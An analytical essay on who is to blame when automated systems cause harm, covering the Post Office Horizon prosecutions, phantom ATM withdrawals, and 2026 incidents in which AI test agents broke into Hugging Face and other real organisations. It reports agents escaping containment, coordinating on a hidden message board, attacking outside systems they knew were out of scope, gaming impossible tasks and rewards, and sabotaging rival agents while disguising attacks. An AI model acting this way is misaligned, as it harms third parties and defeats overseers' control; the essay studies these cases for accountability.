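The amount of work a machine does is a poor measure of its agency, though people often use it as one. A hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows why. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

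The campaign was highly automated, but its purpose came from people, so in DeepMind's terms it was misuse. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps. They also deceived Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. According to Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), different copies of Claude received the work in pieces that looked harmless. The campaign would not have happened without the hackers, who might well have run a slower and smaller one without Claude.

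In the Replit incident, by contrast, the agent needed only a few steps to delete the records, but Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The share of steps that a machine performs is therefore a poor guide to whether it acted on its own account. A better test is whether the result departs from what the people directing the machine wanted. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. By this test, Claude's clearest independent contribution was these failings, which nobody had asked for and which slowed the hackers down.

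Several outside experts doubted the report. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting the models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had withheld the technical traces that security companies usually share to help defenders look for the same intruders. Some noted that a company selling AI for cyber defence gains from a story about AI attacks.

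The criticism of the percentage is fair. Outsiders cannot check it, and a figure of 80% to 90% means little unless readers know whether it counts commands, hours or decisions. The broader doubt, that AI agents could do most of an intrusion, is now harder to defend, because agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone telling them to. Neither point affects the question of agency, because the critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated how much the machine did but did not dispute that people had chosen whom to attack.

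### Harm from agents that prompt one another

It is hardest to hold a person responsible when agents trigger one another's actions. Observers can easily think this has happened when it hasn't. During the work for *Agents of Chaos*, two agents seemed to have got stuck in an endless exchange on their own, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

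The researchers later produced a real exchange on purpose. Someone who owned neither agent told Flux and another agent, Ash, to answer each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, though nobody had asked for one, and Flux set up a permanent task to check for new messages. The person's instruction explains why the conversation began and continued, but not what the agents built. In another case, an agent called Doug, unprompted by any researcher, warned a second agent that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

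Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes a starker example, from an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers gave several agents access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they were fighting. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and sabotaged each other's work, and one disguised its attack as a routine health check. Some later called a truce, apologised and asked for a human to intervene.

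Nobody had told the agents to attack, and each instruction was harmless by itself. But the researchers had created the conditions for the fighting by choosing tasks that clashed and giving the agents wide powers. The experiment shows how such a conflict can escalate but not how often one would arise. In a company, two managers might each give an agent a sensible task without knowing about the other's. An investigator could then fairly ask why nobody was in charge of the whole system, which would shift the blame back to the organisation.

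The but-for test is also hard to apply to interacting agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on this experiment and others, and Machine quotes its warning that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make the same one. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent share a system, any of them would delete a certain file, and one does so first. If an investigator imagines that copy absent, another deletes the file, so by the test the first copy did not cause the deletion. The test works only if the investigator imagines all the copies absent or the model they share changed. In such a case it makes more sense to name the model as the cause than any single agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the related question of whether one would hold every version of a machine responsible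 for what a single example did.

How far a person can be at fault depends on who could control the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them and has little excuse for not examining how they interact. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, and fault may lie with the rules or with whoever broke them. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent there that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. The harm may then be impossible to trace to any one person's choices.

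Even so, somebody usually connected the agent to that environment and could have disconnected it. Matthias's gap is widest where no such person exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it does harm, there will be no responsible person to find. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owners stay out of reach, and suggests that courts could seize the agent's funds in the same way. The victim could then collect some money without anyone having to decide whether the agent was to blame.

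## The view that blame follows power over the evidence

The first four views each name a culprit, while a fifth concerns how people choose one. Its supporters hold that whoever controls a system's records and employs the people who can interpret them tends to decide what a failure is blamed on, and usually blames someone else. Because this view is about attributions, it is compatible with any of the other views about causes. For example, a bank may blame a customer because nobody can contradict the bank, and the customer may also have been careless.

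### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were becoming less and less accountable for the harm done by computers. She named four barriers to accountability, which "Accountability in an Algorithmic Society" (2022) later applied to machine learning.

Nissenbaum's first barrier is the problem of many hands. When a large group builds a system, each member contributes a small part and nobody seems to have caused the result. Her main example was the Therac-25. The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. She accepted that complex software will always contain some errors, but thought that developers used this to excuse errors that careful work would have caught. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as when a clerk says that "the computer" got a bill wrong and the customer stops asking who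 entered the data or wrote the program. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies claim full property rights in their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nissenbaum cared mainly about accountability and less about liability. She still wanted the law to hold some software producers liable even without proof of fault, because this would give them a reason to take more care.

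Nissenbaum's four barriers explain well how blame disappears, but less well how an innocent person comes to be blamed. In the third, people protect themselves by blaming the machine, whereas in the two British disputes that best support the fifth view, institutions protected themselves by insisting that the machine was right.

### The phantom withdrawals

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many British bank customers said their statements showed cash-machine withdrawals they had not made, which the press called "phantom" withdrawals. According to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*, banks usually replied that their computer systems were highly secure and that the customer, or more often the customer's spouse, was at fault. Banks took some persistent complainants to court for deception.

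In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson examined the causes of cash machine fraud. Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. He found that most frauds resulted from mistakes in building and managing the systems, and that hardly any involved the sophisticated code-breaking that designers had prepared for. The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program errors, cards stolen in the post and theft by bank staff. In a later talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), he also listed bad design choices, such as printing customers' full account numbers on receipts.

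Before the litigation, the government minister responsible for banking put the banks' error rate at one transaction in 1.5 million. Once lawyers began to question the banks' claims, the banks admitted to one in 34,000, about 44 times higher. In a country with a billion withdrawals a year, that rate means about 30,000 wrong transactions, yet it still sounds low enough to make a complaint look dishonest. The error rate doesn't show how likely a complaint is to be false, because customers complain only about withdrawals that look wrong to them. If 10,000 customers complained about real errors and 10,000 others lied, half of all complaints would be genuine, however rare errors were among all withdrawals.

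An individual customer could not make this argument without the bank's figures. Anderson describes a teenage girl who pleaded guilty in 1985 to stealing £40 from her father, because her lawyers told her she had no defence. The supposed theft later turned out to be a clerical error by the bank.

American customers were in a stronger position. In a 1980 case against Citibank, a New York judge believed a customer who denied making withdrawals, and refused to rule that a machine's records must outweigh a credible witness's testimony. Federal rules came to require banks to refund a disputed electronic transaction unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. Banks then fitted many American cash machines with video cameras that could show who had made a withdrawal.

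Anderson thought this difference affected security as well as fairness. In a 2001 essay, "Why Information Security Is Hard", he argued that British banks grew careless because customers bore the losses, while American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security. The argument is plausible, since a bank that must pay for unexplained withdrawals has a reason to explain them. But it rests on a comparison of a few countries whose banks differed in other ways, and on fraud figures that banks preferred to keep secret. In *ATM Fraud and British Banks* (2005), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that British banks had used the legal system to avoid fixing the problem, and thought it lucky that criminals never discovered the worst weakness.

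John Munden, a police constable near Cambridge, complained to the Halifax Building Society in 1992 about six withdrawals totalling £460. The Halifax said its system was secure, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to obtain money by deception. Magistrates convicted him in February 1994. Before his appeal, the prosecution produced an expert report supporting the Halifax's system, and the defence asked for the same access for its own expert, Anderson. The Halifax refused. The court then excluded the computer evidence, and Munden was acquitted in 1996.

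In acquitting, the court decided only that one side could not rely on records that the other side was not allowed to test. It did not establish who had taken the money, and it was probably right to leave the cause unknown.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover the difference if they held less cash than Horizon recorded. When they could not explain a shortfall, the Post Office, the alleged victim, often investigated and prosecuted them itself. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. Many subpostmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting.

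The Horizon case did not require a break-in, but the prosecutions treated each shortfall as the work of an insider. They made sense only if the software added up correctly and nobody else could change a branch's accounts, and neither was true.

A group of 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the judge found that Horizon's errors had produced false shortfalls many times, and that the system's original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied in 2015. A prosecutor therefore could not infer from a changed account that the subpostmaster had changed it, although remote access does not prove that Fujitsu staff caused any particular shortfall.

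Seema Misra's trial in 2010 shows how control of the evidence worked. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She blamed Horizon, and her expert looked for faults, but he depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for data. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system. Shortly before the trial, staff of the two companies had discussed a newly identified error that made some branches' accounts wrong, and had warned in their notes that disclosing it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Misra's lawyers did not learn of the error. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

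In 2012 the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to review complaints. The Post Office refused to give them all the prosecution files they asked for and ended their contract in 2015. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose errors he knew about, but lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. Helpline staff had also told callers that nobody else was having such problems, so each caller had reason to think the mistake was their own.

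The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more.

A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The inquiry estimated that courts had convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon data. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, counts at least seven suicides among the victims. The inquiry put the possible number at 13 or more, including people who were not subpostmasters.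 The first volume mainly covers the harm and compensation, and leaves the detailed account of who knew what to later volumes.

The other views also explain part of the Horizon case. The errors in the software were design errors, and the Post Office failed as an organisation. Harold Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* describes the cause as an unreliable accounting system combined with a management in denial. But a faulty program could only produce a wrong number. To turn that number into a conviction, someone had to present it as reliable and keep contrary evidence from the court, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could do that.

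Their advantages continued after the scandal was exposed. The Post Office and the government set up the schemes that compensate victims, and Hyde describes the process as slow and adversarial. Much of the money from the 2019 High Court settlement went to legal costs and to the investors who had funded the case. Fujitsu has said it has a moral obligation to contribute, but in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu's position is close to Nissenbaum's ownership without liability, though it arises because no court order or agreement requires Fujitsu to pay, rather than from a licence.

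### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the Post Office's task easier. In 1999 Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had concluded in 1997 that the section "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette reports. It believed that most computer errors were either obvious at once or caused by mistakes in the data people entered.

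Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. Stephen Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, says the threshold for raising this doubt is low in principle. In practice, the error reports needed to raise it usually belong to the side relying on the software.

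The Post Office had supported the change. Computer Weekly found that in 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission that the old requirement was "somewhat onerous" when prosecuting people such as subpostmasters. An organisation that would later hold the evidence therefore helped to lower the standard that its evidence had to meet. Horizon did not yet exist, so this does not show that the Post Office foresaw false prosecutions.

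Even so, the effect of the presumption is easy to exaggerate. In the Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist Nick Wallis explains how it shifts the burden, but says he knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. An article in The Justice Gap points out that admissible evidence is not necessarily accurate, and asks why defence lawyers did not challenge it. Misra's lawyers did challenge it, and lost. The old rule might not have helped her either. In a 1993 case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the computer behind a shop's tills because she was familiar with how it worked, so a court would surely have accepted a Fujitsu engineer. The notes about the known error would have helped Misra more than a different presumption.

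In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists including Mason and Thimbleby proposed that parties relying on a computer system should first disclose its known errors and how they manage those errors. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) went further in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* and asked for the burden of proving reliability to move to the prosecution, including for AI systems.

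Successive governments have resisted a general requirement because nearly every criminal case now involves a computer. The Ministry of Justice warned that a restored section 69 could cover even text messages and emails. It suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs. It would also leave out breathalyser readings, which is harder to justify because software helps calculate many of them.

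Baroness Chakrabarti tried to restore section 69 in February 2026 with an amendment to a bill on victims and courts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew it after the minister suggested there might be another way forward. By March the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, which can be changed without an Act of Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, welcomed this but said it would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it.

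The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write those rules, took up the matter in May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. These would encourage lawyers to comply with conditions that already apply to hearsay and business records, so they are much narrower than section 69. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made at the end of June, did not alter the part of the rules that deals with hearsay, so the presumption remains despite Parliament's most direct attempt to remove it.

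American rule-makers have been cautious too. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony, but in May it put off action for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Utah adopted its own rule on such evidence in March, as the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) show.

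The courts' own systems may also need this scrutiny. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a software error that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

### Infallible machines and autonomous ones

When money is missing, an institution that calls its system infallible is accusing someone of taking the money, even if it names nobody. British banks accused customers in this way, and the Post Office accused subpostmasters. The subpostmasters are an extreme example of a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

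Calling a machine autonomous can clear the user of blame while still protecting the owner. If the machine made its own decision, then neither the user nor, apparently, the company that built or deployed it did. Air Canada made this argument about its chatbot, and the tribunal rejected it. Critics have made a related charge against OpenAI over its account of how its agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

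The evidence for the first half of this pattern is much stronger than for the second. Banks and the Post Office secured convictions by insisting that their machines were reliable, but no company has yet had comparable success by claiming that its machine acted alone. Amazon, which sells Kiro, instead denied that the agent's autonomy was the issue. A company that merely uses someone else's agent has less reason to defend it and might be more tempted to blame its autonomy.

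AI agents could make the imbalance worse. Anderson could learn a good deal from a bank's records and former employees. But to tell whether an agent's action was rare or typical, an investigator has to run the same version of the model many times with the same instructions and tools. Often only the developer can do that, and it may since have replaced the model. The customer may hold the instructions and the log of actions, so neither company has all the evidence, and an injured third party may have none.

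### When a self-serving account is true

An accusation can be true even when the accuser has a motive to blame somebody else. Some bank customers did lie about withdrawals, and some subpostmasters probably stole. If critics dismissed every explanation that suited the accuser, they would make the Post Office's mistake in reverse, because they would be judging the cause by who was speaking.

A better approach is to ask whether the institution would have said the same thing if it had been at fault. Suppose half of all complaints about withdrawals are genuine. If a bank rejects every complaint, an outsider learns nothing from a rejection, and the chance that the complaint is genuine is still one in two. Suppose instead that the bank investigates, and rejects 90% of false complaints but only 10% of genuine ones. A rejected complaint is then nine times as likely to be false as genuine. The bank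 has the same motive in both cases, but its rejections are evidence only in the second. Even then, customers need some way to check that the bank really investigates.

By this standard, an account is more credible when it includes admissions that its author could have left out. CrowdStrike listed six of its own missing or faulty checks after the 2024 crash, and AWS blamed a defect in its own automation for its large outage in October 2025. Both cases also count against the claim that those who control the evidence always blame others. But they may be weaker evidence than they seem. Millions of machines failed at once in the CrowdStrike crash, and many unrelated services failed in the AWS outage, so no customer could plausibly have been the cause. Horizon's errors appeared one branch at a time, so each time there was someone nearby to suspect.

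The fifth view also relies on cases chosen in hindsight. Writers remember the Post Office because it was wrong, and few write about banks that correctly rejected dishonest claims. Horizon and the phantom withdrawals show that control of the evidence can produce false attributions on a large scale, but not how often it does.

When the records no longer exist, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter, but was now opposing the first appeal against a conviction based on it. The subpostmaster has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported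 in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that such convictions were unsafe. The Post Office might still be right about an individual case, but a criminal court should not assume that Capture worked if nobody can now show that it did.

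## Whether the models or their makers caused the 2026 laboratory breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case gives some support to all five views. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards, and its test environment failed to contain the agents. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote that doing so was outside their task. OpenAI also holds most of the evidence. Whether the models made the difference depends on what another model would have done in the same test and what these models would have done in a more secure one.

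### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In most of them, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and a research model it did not intend to release. It ran the exercises in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking to measure everything they could do.

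According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained login details and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs weeks before the breach.

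*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside investigation by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They used about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered how to leave one another notes on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their exercise was impossible to complete as set.

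Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked. Early news coverage had said they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

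### The case against OpenAI

Eight days after OpenAI admitted its part, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the company had "disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its own containment" and exposed another company to harm without any outside oversight. She quoted Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She also objected to OpenAI's announcement, which described models so capable and determined that they had fought their way out. She thought this apology also served as an advertisement.

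Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint in an interview, saying that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the breach, and that talk of autonomous models let it escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport said that getting past restrictions and into servers is exactly what systems are supposed to do in ExploitGym. He argued that OpenAI gave a hacking tool a hard problem, left it alone and was careless about where it could go. He relied on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been training its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic, and that it had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident".

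Klonick and Newport wrote before the August reports, relying on little more than OpenAI's announcement and other people's comments. The reports have since made their case stronger. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that fetched software for them and could reach the internet. They used this service both to get onto the internet and as their message board. OpenAI had discovered in early July that agents had taken over the service. It rebuilt the service, closed the openings it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

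OpenAI also gave its agents exercises that apparently had no solution. In its own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay written after the reports came out, centres its argument on the agents having a task with no answer and no way to quit.

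OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for things it was not supposed to use. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The agent got round the limits of its environment, changed the time and earned its reward. This was a specification error, because the reward depended only on the result. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Anyone who blames the model's character therefore has to explain why the people who shaped it are not also to blame.

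The weakest part of this reading is Klonick's claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The agents got out by finding flaws in the internal service that its maker did not know about, which is more like picking a lock. A company that tests its models' hacking ability should expect them to try hacking its own systems, so this doesn't excuse OpenAI, but ordinary care might not have been enough to stop them. Newport also overstates what ExploitGym asks for, because the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in one piece of software. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

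### The case against the models

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A company could write that to protect itself, but the best evidence for it is the agents' own written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues read in raw form. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the exercise.

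Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators searched all their records for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

The breach is a fairly clear case of misalignment in Google DeepMind's sense, if what an agent wrote before it acted counts as evidence of what it knew. The agents could also recognise a limit and keep to it. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. It dropped the idea when another replied that this would mean manipulating a real person. This happened while the same agents were breaking into a real company, so it is hard to argue that they had no notion of what was off limits.

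Responsibility for the agents' mistake about the scorer is harder to assign. They believed that someone was checking how they got their answers, but nobody was. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it. Most would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known that their methods weren't being checked. Their belief was fairly reasonable. They had formed it by reading the research paper on ExploitGym, and OpenAI had helped to create it by telling them in its instructions that other approaches would fail.

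These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They scanned only 10 to 30 records to judge whether agents understood that they were out of bounds. The quotations leave little doubt that some did. The number is less certain, although a model that adopts the agents' point of view is more likely to have missed bad behaviour than to have invented it.

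### What "rogue" means

Much of the public argument was about whether the agents had "gone rogue", and the two sides often meant different things by the phrase. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that they had not, since the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". He was denying that it had rebelled or become malicious. Hobbhahn called it rogue, but only in the sense that it had done something its makers clearly did not intend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also explains the breach without malice, calling it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wished Hugging Face harm, so Woodward and Hobbhahn are both right, given what each meant by "rogue".

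In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that the breach showed both that the laboratories are responsible for what their models do and that the most advanced models are "not fully under the control of their makers". He also rejected the theory that the breach was a marketing stunt, because whatever OpenAI gained from looking powerful would hardly make up for showing customers that its product might attack other companies.

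Newton is right that the two claims are compatible. They concern different but-for causes, much as the claims by Amazon and the Financial Times' sources about Kiro did. Hugging Face would have been safe if the agents had stayed within their task or if the environment had contained them. This leaves open how much difference each cause made.

### What the investigators were allowed to ask

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well the company had responded.

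Within this scope, the investigators traced the breach to both the agents' reasoning and the impossible exercises, but they could not have found the containment negligent, however bad it was. Someone who reads only their report will learn a great deal about what the agents did wrong and very little about what OpenAI did wrong, and could easily mistake this imbalance for a finding about where the fault lay.

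Wijk and colleagues disclosed these terms. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text. They also wrote that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. These conditions do not make their findings about the agents doubtful, but they are a milder version of what happened with Horizon, where the owner of the records decided what an outsider could examine.

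OpenAI's own report does deal with containment. In it, the company admits that it gave the agents a shared login and that its rewards encouraged them to probe. These admissions are fairly credible because they hurt the company. OpenAI also claims that its commercial products are much safer, but it benefits from that claim and nobody outside has checked it. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their job.

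### The tests at Anthropic and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. Three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. In each incident, a model had been given a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside partner in running the tests.

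Klonick's metaphor of the open door fits this case better than it fits OpenAI's, because Claude did not have to break out of anything. Until a model had reason to doubt what it had been told, its attack was a mistake in DeepMind's sense, and the person who left the environment online contributed more to it than the model did.

A model's behavior after that point tells us more about the model. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real, and one of them stopped. All three were in a wrongly connected environment, so the difference must come from the models, the details of each target or chance. Six runs are too few to tell which. Google's Gemini reportedly stopped too, which would have limited the harm, but only after it had gained access.

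Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate probably understates how often Claude attacks a real company when it can. The total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, and in most of them it presumably never came across a real target. The calculation should divide by only the runs in which it had the chance to attack one.

### The same setting with a different model

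OpenAI's test also allows a rough comparison between two models in the same setting. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the outside investigation, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%, with the research model accounting for nearly all the rest. At first sight, the research model therefore appears to be at fault.

It does not, because 5% is Sol's share of the activity, and comparing how often each model misbehaved also requires knowing how many runs each had. If Sol made up a fraction *s* of all runs, the research model's activity per run was 19*s*/(1 − *s*) times Sol's. The research model was therefore more active per run only if Sol made up more than 5% of the runs.

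| Sol's share of all runs | Research model's activity per run, compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| 1% | About one-fifth |
| 5% | Equal |
| 25% | About 6 times |
| 50% | 19 times |

Neither report gives the number of runs for each model. Wijk and colleagues say only that there were tens of thousands in total. How much an agent did also depended on how long OpenAI let it work, so a fair comparison would have to match the models' time limits too.

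Even the right number of runs would not be enough, because the agents influenced one another. Agents using the research model did most of the early work and posted what they found, so Sol's agents could follow them. Sol might not have done this on its own. But Sol is sold to the public and did join in, so the behavior was not limited to an experimental prototype. On 19 July, agents using a third OpenAI model broke further into the company's own systems with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. Three models from one company probably share much of their training, so a model from another company would make a better comparison.

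Agents running on the same model did not all behave the same way. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen login details but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A single refusal among hundreds of participants is weak evidence of restraint, and some of the agents that never joined may have been busy with something else.

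About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the message board, or 6% at most. Most did not, even though they ran on the same models and had the same faulty containment. The agents that used it tended to have exercises that nobody could solve, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could work. OpenAI chose both of these test conditions.

### The same model in a different setting

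After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. According to its report, that tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's commercial products use, instead of the sparse instructions it gives research models.

If this is right, the setting matters a great deal, which supports Klonick and Khlaaf. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" suggests the best result rather than the average. The report credits the software around ChatGPT in one passage and the software around Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, but it was probably not the research model, because the company had stopped running that one on 25 July.

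A hundredfold drop may also be too small. Suppose one run in 100 tried to break out in the July setting, and the commercial setting cut this to one in 10,000. In a test with 30,000 runs, attempts would fall from 300 to three. If agents can still leave one another notes, a single success among those three could be enough to start the rest.

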